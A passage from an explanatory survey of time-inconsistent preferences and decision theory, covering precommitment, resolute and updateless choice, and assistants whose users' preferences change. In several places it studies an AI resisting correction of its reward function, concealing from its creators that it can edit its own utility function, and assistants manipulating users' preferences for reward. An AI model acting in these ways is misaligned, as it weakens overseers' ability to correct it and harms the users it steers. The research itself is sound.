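A fixed utility function doesn't keep an agent consistent if its beliefs change in the wrong way. Suppose a drone always assigns a utility of 1 to handing its owner a sandwich at home and 0.6 to doing so at the office, and the owner's text about where to deliver it is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a text that reads "office" makes the office 80% likely, so flying there scores 0.48 and flying home scores 0.2. If the later drone trusts the text too little and thinks the office is only 60% likely, it scores the flights at 0.36 and 0.4 and flies home. The earlier drone would want it to fly to the office, although both have the same goal.

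An agent can also lack a single probability to update. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, as in a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins. Otherwise, the agent learns that it isn't yellow and bets on red or black. The agent ranks bets by their lowest possible chance of winning.

Before the draw, the agent has a 2/3 chance of winning if it plans to bet on black, because it then wins on any ball that isn't red. If it plans to bet on red, its chance might be only 1/3, because there might be no yellow balls. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, betting on red still gives it at least a 1/3 chance, but betting on black might give it none, because there might be no black balls. It therefore abandons its plan and bets on red.

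*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) shows that if we keep Savage's other assumptions about rational choice but replace the sure-thing principle with dynamic consistency, the agent must update by Bayes' rule. So an agent may be able to depart from expected utility in how it treats risk, as Machina proposed, but under these assumptions it must still learn by Bayes' rule.

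### When others predict the choice

The proof also assumes that two policies which act alike until h_n are equally likely to reach it. This can fail when someone predicts what the agent will do at h_n.

The usual example is a hitchhiker problem that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is stranded in the desert with no money on it. A driver offers to take it to town if it will pay on arrival, but drives off alone if the agent seems unlikely to pay. Suppose reaching town is worth 100, paying costs 1, staying in the desert is worth 0, and the driver predicts correctly 90% of the time.

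| Policy in town | Score before the driver decides | Score in town |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 | 99 |
| Don't pay | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 100 |

The agent has the same utility function in both places and updates correctly on getting the ride. But p is 0.9 for the policy of paying and 0.1 for the other, so the score in the desert depends on p as well as on what happens in town. For paying to be the better policy with these figures, the driver only needs to be right more than about 50.3% of the time. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on sequential decision theory, point out that employers predict whether employees are trustworthy and that someone predicting an AI might be able to read its source code.

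Whether the agent is dynamically inconsistent here depends on how it evaluates a policy. If in the desert it counts the policy's effect on the driver, its earlier self wants to pay and its later self doesn't. If it counts only what its actions cause, then even in the desert it judges that it should keep the money if it gets to town, because paying there can't cause a ride that has already happened. Its two selves then agree about every continuation, so the agent is dynamically consistent, but the driver will probably leave it behind.

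The agent is not reflectively consistent, though. If it could rewrite its decision rule before the driver looked at it, it would become an agent that pays, because the rewrite would cause the driver to expect payment. This would raise its expected score from 10 to 89.1, so it would give up to 79.1 for the chance to rewrite the rule. It would see no point in doing so after the driver had made the prediction, because it counts only what it causes and the rewrite could no longer cause the ride.

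Treating actions as evidence doesn't solve the problem either. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the transparent one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't affect what the opaque box already contains. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because taking it alone is evidence that the million is there.

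Once in town, however, the hitchhiker already knows that it got the ride. Paying would not be evidence of any further benefit, so an evidential agent also keeps the money. Everitt and colleagues describe one evidential agent that treats only its next action as evidence and another that treats its whole future policy as evidence. Waiting for the driver reveals little about what the first agent will do later. The second can infer in the desert that its plan to keep the money makes a ride unlikely, but it still can't count on itself to pay. Both agents are time consistent by the paper's definition, which requires the policy to choose the action with the highest value at every history.

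In a comment on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy observes that an agent designing a successor would normally give it the agent's current utility function. That would stop the V_a drone from disagreeing with its successor. It wouldn't help the hitchhiker, because a successor with the same goal and the same decision rule would also keep the money. The hitchhiker needs a successor with the same goal but a different decision rule.

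An agent can also be reflectively consistent without being dynamically consistent. A naive robot that uses V_f expects its later selves to carry out its plan, so it sees no benefit in replacing its decision rule and would refuse to pay even a small fee to do so. That expectation is wrong, and a robot with better foresight would not refuse. Hu and Zhou describe how a naive agent could improve its predictions by repeatedly observing what it does and planning again on the assumption that its later selves will act that way. In a problem with T periods, it needs at most T − 1 rounds to behave like a sophisticated agent, because each round corrects its expectations at least one step further back from the end.

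## How an agent can act when its later selves will disagree

An agent that foresees a conflict with its later selves can take away their options, plan around what they will do, or keep to its own plan regardless. Its designer can also change the value function so that the conflict never arises. Most of these remedies favour the earliest self, whose preferences aren't always the ones that should prevail.

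### Binding the later self

To precommit, an agent needs a device that holds its later selves to the plan that scored best at the start. On the household robot's grid, such a device would be worth up to 0.15, the gap between the committed robot's 0.8 and the sophisticated robot's 0.65. People also pay for such devices. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) mentions someone who pays a personal trainer to force them out of bed at 6 a.m.

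A commitment device has to bind a later self that may be as capable as the self that set it up. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence that leaves its later self with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information. The later self would know what the earlier self wanted and that the earlier self had been better placed to decide, so it might follow the old plan rather than risk a serious mistake. This works only if the earlier self can say what to do in every situation that is likely to arise. It is also dangerous, because a weakened agent may make poor decisions about everything else.

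Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, object that an agent's original plan can be a poor guide if events don't unfold as it expected, especially over a long period. They would prefer an agent that acts for a person to keep its plan open to revision. This objection is good against a fixed list of actions but weaker against a policy, which already has a response to every history, including the unlikely ones. Still, the policy is only as good as the model it is based on, and an agent that has bound itself can't correct a mistake in that model.

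The best initial plan can also be hard to find. Planning algorithms usually work backwards from the last step, assuming that the rest of a best plan is the best plan from that point on. This assumption fails when the agent's selves disagree and each uses its own score. If the first self averages a utility over complete histories, the agent can avoid the problem by using the first self's utility at every step. This doesn't work with a penalty on variance, because the value of a choice on one branch depends on what happens on the others. Lesmana and Pun note that special techniques exist for some of these criteria, but that the general alternative of checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a five-step plan has 31 decision points, which gives more than two billion policies.

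### A game between selves

An agent that can't commit to its future actions can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each self chooses the action at one step and scores the result in its own way. If the game has a last step, the agent can solve it by backward induction, as the sophisticated robot did on its grid. It first works out what the last self would choose, then finds each earlier self's best action given what the later selves would do.

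In Lattimore and Hutter's three-step example, the first self gives the steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, and the second self gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. The first self can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take a reward of 1 and let the second self choose how to continue.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | First self's score | Second self's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
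| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self likes the last row best, but if it lets the second self choose, the second self will take the 3 immediately and leave the first self with 5. A sophisticated agent therefore takes the 4 at the start and scores 8.

The solution is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no self, in any situation, could do better by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. Backward induction finds one whenever the game is finite. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one also exists when the agent never stops, however its weights change with age. They assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the reward still to come eventually counts for almost nothing. To prove this, they cut off all reward after some step T, find an equilibrium of the shortened game, and let T grow. Some sequence of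 these equilibria matches a single policy on more and more of the early choices, and that policy is an equilibrium of the endless game.

There may be more than one equilibrium, however. The agent that looks only two steps ahead has two if it can collect 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. In one, it would take the reward at any odd step and wait at any even one, so it takes 1/2 immediately. In the other, it would do the reverse, so it waits once and takes 2/3.

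The cut-off in the proof shows where the two equilibria come from. If the rewards stop after step 20, the self at step 20 takes its reward, the self at step 19 waits for it, and the self at step 18 takes its own reward because it doesn't count step 20. Working backwards, every even self takes the reward. If the rewards stop after step 21, every odd self does. The first action can therefore depend on whether a distant last step is odd or even, and the endless game has no last step to determine which equilibrium is played. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the equilibrium it prefers, since it moves first. But this works only if the later selves expect the same equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter regard the difficulty as another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

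Sophisticated choice also requires the agent to predict its later selves correctly. A learning agent must predict both what it will believe about the reward and what it will do. It could improve its predictions by watching itself, and Hu and Zhou use the number of rounds this takes to measure how inconsistent an agent's preferences are. In their casino example, the more gamblers distort probabilities, the more rounds they need.

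### Learning the equilibrium

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find these equilibria. It treats the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, but here the next self scores what follows differently from the present self. The agent has to keep track of how its later selves will act and, separately, how its present self scores the results.

Lesmana and Pun's method, backward policy iteration, works on problems with a fixed last step. It holds the later selves' actions fixed, estimates how the present self would score each of its own actions, picks the best, and moves back a step. An improvement for one self can harm another, so the standard guarantee that each revision makes the policy at least as good from every starting point no longer applies. Lesmana and Pun instead prove that the policy improves in a lexicographic sense, with the selves'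 scores compared in a fixed order, as a dictionary compares letters. In finite problems, the method therefore stops at an equilibrium. They also derive versions that learn from simulated experience and test them on choosing an investment portfolio with a high average return and a low variance.

The theory is less settled when the agent can act at any moment rather than in steps. A self that controls only an instant has almost no effect on the outcome, so researchers define an equilibrium by letting it deviate for a short interval and then shrinking that interval. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) uses such a definition for preferences that depend on the agent's current state. *Variance strikes back* (2025) discusses several rival definitions and cites a variance-penalized problem that has no equilibrium under one of the stricter definitions. Lattimore and Hutter's existence result therefore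 doesn't automatically carry over to this setting.

Algorithms for this setting are recent. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) studies equilibria of a slightly altered problem. Such alterations commonly add a bonus for randomness to encourage the agent to explore. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) lists conceptual and technical difficulties with random policies and uses deterministic ones instead. It still describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

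### Keeping to the plan without a device

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another approach, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and later follows that plan because of its earlier decision, even though it could do something it would otherwise prefer. A resolute Ulysses sails past the Sirens untied and continues home.

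One objection to resolute choice is that the later self has no reason to keep to the plan. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a resolute agent plans to collect rewards of 1, 1 and 3. The second self can then score 9 by taking the 3 immediately or 6 by keeping to the plan. The first self has already passed up the 4, and the second self cannot change that.

McClennen replies that the second self should compare plans as well as actions. If the agent were disposed to abandon the plan, its first self would have foreseen this and taken the 4, leaving the second self with 0. Compared with sophisticated choice, resolute choice raises the first self's score from 8 to 9 and the second self's from 0 to 6. Ulysses may be in the same position. If he still dislikes humiliation once he hears the song, both his selves would rather go home untied than tied to the mast.

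This reply works only if both selves gain, which doesn't always happen. In the gym example, the sophisticated agent goes straight home. A resolute agent would buy the membership and exercise, which its first self scores at 1. But its second self scores exercising at −1 and would prefer never to have had a membership. The second self gains nothing from resoluteness, so the appeal to a shared benefit gives it no reason to exercise.

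Even when both selves gain, the reply shows that an agent benefits from being resolute, but it is less clear that the agent benefits from complying once the first self has acted. Philosophers disagree about whether the benefit of being resolute is enough to make compliance rational. A designer may not need to settle that question, because the designer can build an agent that follows its plans. But an agent that can rewrite its own rules will then have a motive to remove the rule that it follow its plans, unless its later self gives some weight to the plan itself. In that case, the designer has changed what the later self values, and the two selves no longer disagree in the same way.

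### Choosing the whole policy once

Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai put forward in 2009, goes further. At each history, the agent works out which policy would have scored best at the very beginning and takes the action that this policy gives for the history it is in:

action at h_n = π*(h_n), where π* is the policy with the highest score at the start

An updateless agent responds to what it observes, but it doesn't use its observations to score the policies again. Its later self has no separate choice to make, so the two selves have nothing to disagree about in practice. Unlike a resolute agent, an updateless agent doesn't need to have made a plan beforehand, because it can work out the original policy when it needs it.

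This helps the hitchhiker in the desert. If the agent's score accounts for how its policy affects the driver's prediction, paying is the better policy at the start. The agent so evaluated pays when it reaches town, even if it doesn't think about the question until then.

The main objection to an updateless agent is that it may act on a score it knows is out of date. Suppose a person who can reliably predict the agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will give the agent 100, but only if they predict that it would have paid them 1 after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5. After tails, the updateless agent pays 1 and gets nothing, although it knows it can no longer receive the 100.

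When an agent learns its values later, the result of updateless planning depends on whether its initial scoring of policies accounts for that learning. An updateless drone using the full-history value function, V, plans to fly wherever its owner's text directs it and earns 0.8 on average. With the change-averse value function, V_a, the drone keeps using its initial weights, which are even odds, to choose a policy. Even when the text makes it certain that its owner is at the office, it flies home, and it earns 0.5 on average, like the committed drone.

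An updateless agent handles a user's correction even worse. Suppose an updateless agent on the rocks-and-diamonds grid scores every policy by the reward function stored at the start, which wrongly favours rocks. It has no reason to walk around the user, because it knows it will keep acting on the original function whatever the user stores. It walks straight past, lets the user correct both numbers, and gathers a rock. It scores −20 by the function the user intended. The agent that ignores changes would also have walked past, but would then have acted on the correction.

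A designer can avoid this by including the possibility of correction in the initial score, as a direct learner does when it treats the user's action as evidence. That works only for values that the designer or agent has already listed. If the drone's two candidate utility functions reward deliveries to the home and the office, and the owner texts that they are in a park, the policy will include some response to that text, but neither utility function will reward bringing the sandwich to the park.

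### Changing the value function

A designer can instead remove the disagreement by choosing a value function that meets the condition in the previous section. For a learning agent, V can replace V_f or V_a, but the learning process must then be uninfluenceable to keep the agent from manipulating what it learns. Compensating an agent for a correction, or building it to ignore coming changes, is meant only to stop it from resisting a change to its reward function.

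An agent may also be able to make the repair itself. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an agent that gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + t). It could rewrite the weight as

1 / (1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. A reward due on a given date then keeps the same weight as the date approaches. If the agent will have to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, it scores them at 8 and 10 on Monday. Without the rewrite, it would score them at 16 and 15 on Tuesday and take the 16. If it makes the rewrite on Monday, its scores on Tuesday are still 8 and 10.

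The date of the rewrite determines whether the agent keeps Monday's priorities or Tuesday's. If the agent waits until Tuesday, m is zero, the scores are 16 and 15, and it chooses the option that scores 16. It will act consistently after a rewrite on either day, so consistency doesn't determine which priorities it should keep.

Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an agent might not make the change. Its creators may have prevented it from editing its utility function, or it may put off the change to avoid revealing that it can edit itself. The formula also assumes a single correct count of elapsed time. According to relativity, a copy of the agent that travelled to another solar system at high speed and came back would have counted fewer periods than one that stayed behind, so the two copies might prefer different trade-offs. Miller and Yampolskiy recommend that designers who can choose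 give an agent consistent preferences from the start.

### Why should the earlier self prevail?

Precommitment, resolute choice and updateless choice all make the agent's later actions follow its first evaluation. That would be a mistake for the drone, whose later self knows where its owner is. Following the first evaluation is easier to justify for Ulysses, who learns nothing new at sea, and for a robot whose goal changed because of a lever rather than anything its owner wanted.

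When there is a fact to learn, the cause of the change helps determine which self to favour. A designer should usually favour the later self if good evidence changed its evaluation, and the earlier self if a fault or the agent's own interference changed it. The choice is harder when a person's values change and neither set of values is simply a mistake.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and if he loses them, he wants her to think of him as someone else. In middle age, his ideals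 have faded, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

Usually, the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when something has clouded the person's judgment, as when an addict begs for a cigarette after asking a friend never to give him one, or when Ulysses hears the Sirens. But nothing has clouded the Russian's judgment. His wife can think that he is unable to release her only if she sees her promise as made to his earlier self, who no longer exists to release her.

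Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this reasoning undermines itself. If promises belong to selves rather than to whole persons, one self can't bind another, yet the young Russian is giving away land that his later self will inherit. His wife will also have changed after some twenty years, and if she has changed as much as he has, her earlier self's promise no longer binds her. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her, and it is hard to say which is greater. *How should we treat our future selves?* proposes that the later self has a right to an "open present", a claim to live by its own principles. On this view, people owe their later selves some freedom of choice, even if they expect to dislike how those selves will use it.

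The question would be easier to answer if one part of a person had authority throughout their life. Peysakhovich studies a model that divides a person into a fast system that wants immediate rewards and a slower system that deliberates. Suppose the fast system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the slow one values them at −1 and 1. Choosing the smoothie takes some effort, ψ. For a snack now, the smoothie scores 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the person chooses the smoothie if ψ is below 2. The fast system discounts future rewards more heavily than the slow one, so resisting tomorrow's donut takes less effort. If the fast system multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.5 and the slow system by 0.9, the person chooses tomorrow's smoothie whenever ψ is below 3.6. With ψ between 2 and 3.6, they eat a donut today and would commit to a smoothie for tomorrow. An assistant could then side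 with the slow system at every date, instead of choosing between today's person and tomorrow's. But as Peysakhovich acknowledges, this assumes that the slow system expresses what the person really wants. The model doesn't help with the Russian, who has thought carefully at both ages.

### Giving every self some weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced a similar problem when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2019) argues that the choice should not rest on either set of values alone. He proposes that a person choose as a collective of their past, present and future selves, using their present beliefs about what will happen and a weighted average of those selves' utilities. The possible outcomes should be described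 in enough detail to include everything that any of these selves cares about, because otherwise the answer can change with how finely one divides the possibilities.

Whether averaging removes the disagreement depends on the weights. Suppose the young Russian values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man values giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 10. If each gives his own present values a weight of 2/3 and the other self's values 1/3, the young man scores giving the land away at 6.7 and keeping it at 3.3. The older man's scores are the reverse, so they still disagree. If both give each self a weight of 1/2, they use the same average and can't disagree. With the same weights, if the older man values keeping the land at only 6, giving it away scores 5 and keeping it scores 3 at both ages. Using the same average requires a common scale for the two selves' values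 and agreement on weights that don't shift as the person ages.

The choice can also determine which future self will exist. Suppose someone assigns a value of 4 to adopting a child and 6 to staying child-free. They would keep those values if they stayed child-free, but as a parent they would assign adopting a 9. With equal weights on the present and future selves, adopting scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 and staying child-free scores (6 + 6)/2 = 6. Adopting wins because it creates a self that approves of it, much as the robot's walk to the Cook lever creates a belief that favors making pizzas. Many people would count a parent's later happiness as a good reason to have a child, but few would accept the same argument for taking a drug that made them love whatever they had just bought.

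Pettigrew takes up this difficulty in a later paper on nudges, which steer people towards an option without forcing them. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein object that someone may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew discusses this objection and uses his weighted average to look for a better test.

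### Assistants whose users change

An AI assistant can be in the same position as the Russian's wife. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Unlike the wife, the assistant may have influenced her change of mind. If its designers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health was easier than helping her eat well.

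Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a set of possible reward functions for the user and a rule for how the assistant's actions can change which one the user has. In a simple example, the assistant can at each step either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally doesn't want to be shown them, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want to be shown them always, even if he later lost interest. No policy is best by both sets of preferences.

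The most natural ways to score the assistant each have a different fault.

| Preferences that score each step | Training that resembles it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the start | Fitting a reward model once and then training a system on it | If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps him one, and draws him back if he loses interest |
| Those the user has at that step | Training a recommender system on clicks | The assistant exposes Bob to conspiracies if it plans at least three steps ahead |
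| Those the user has at the end | Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers | The assistant exposes Bob to conspiracies even if it plans only one step ahead |

The three-step figure comes from adding up Bob's reactions. He scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100, so the first two cancel out and the third produces a gain. Scoring by his final preferences removes the initial loss, because by the end Bob approves of the first exposure too.

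An assistant scored by the user's initial preferences can still have a motive to change the user. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows this ambition encourages him to become a poet. Once he is one, he dislikes it and scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because its score still depends on his original preferences.

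These ways of scoring resemble an updateless V_a agent, V_v and V respectively, except that they concern changes in a person rather than in an agent's beliefs. A learning process that only uncovers facts would stop the agent from manipulating its own beliefs, but it wouldn't determine whether Alice should get her fast food, since the assistant may know exactly what she wanted at each time.

Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem either. When outcomes are scored by current preferences, an assistant that planned only two steps ahead would gain nothing by exposing Bob to conspiracies. But an assistant with a short horizon can also miss later harm. Clickbait raises a user's satisfaction at first and then erodes their trust, so a system that considers only the next step always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

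Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring by the preferences the user would have developed without the assistant. This lets Alice change her mind in her own way, but it gives the assistant no credit for helping her develop better preferences. Under their own, more cautious proposal, the assistant may use a policy only if every reward function the user could come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. Among those policies, it should pick one that can't be improved on for one reward function without doing worse for another. This allows influence that all the selves would welcome, but in Bob's case it leaves the assistant with nothing to do.

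A cleverer formula may not be enough, because the same numbers can describe different situations. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercise that Bob hates at first and comes to love, the influence might look desirable, although the mathematics would be the same. Designers therefore have to judge which changes are legitimate, or accept an assistant that often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that an acceptable balance exists, because even without a theory of how to do it, people often manage to help friends whose preferences change.

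### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Whose preferences win | What it needs | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | The first self's | A device that the later self can't undo | The cost of the device, and the chance to correct a mistaken plan |
| Sophisticated choice | Each self's at its own step | Correct predictions of later selves, and a way to choose between equilibria | Any plan that a later self would abandon |
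| Resolute choice | The first self's | A later self that gives weight to the plan | Better options, by the later self's evaluation, that arise along the way |
| Updateless choice | The first self's | A policy for every history, scored at the start | Later values that the initial score doesn't allow for |
| Redesigned value function | Those the designer fixes | A consistent score and, if the agent learns its reward, an uninfluenceable process | Priorities that the fixed score leaves out |
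| Weighted average of selves | All selves', according to their weights | Stable weights and a common scale | Some of what each self wants |
| Acting only when every self benefits or is indifferent | Every self's, through a veto | A harmless default action | Most useful actions when the selves disagree strongly |
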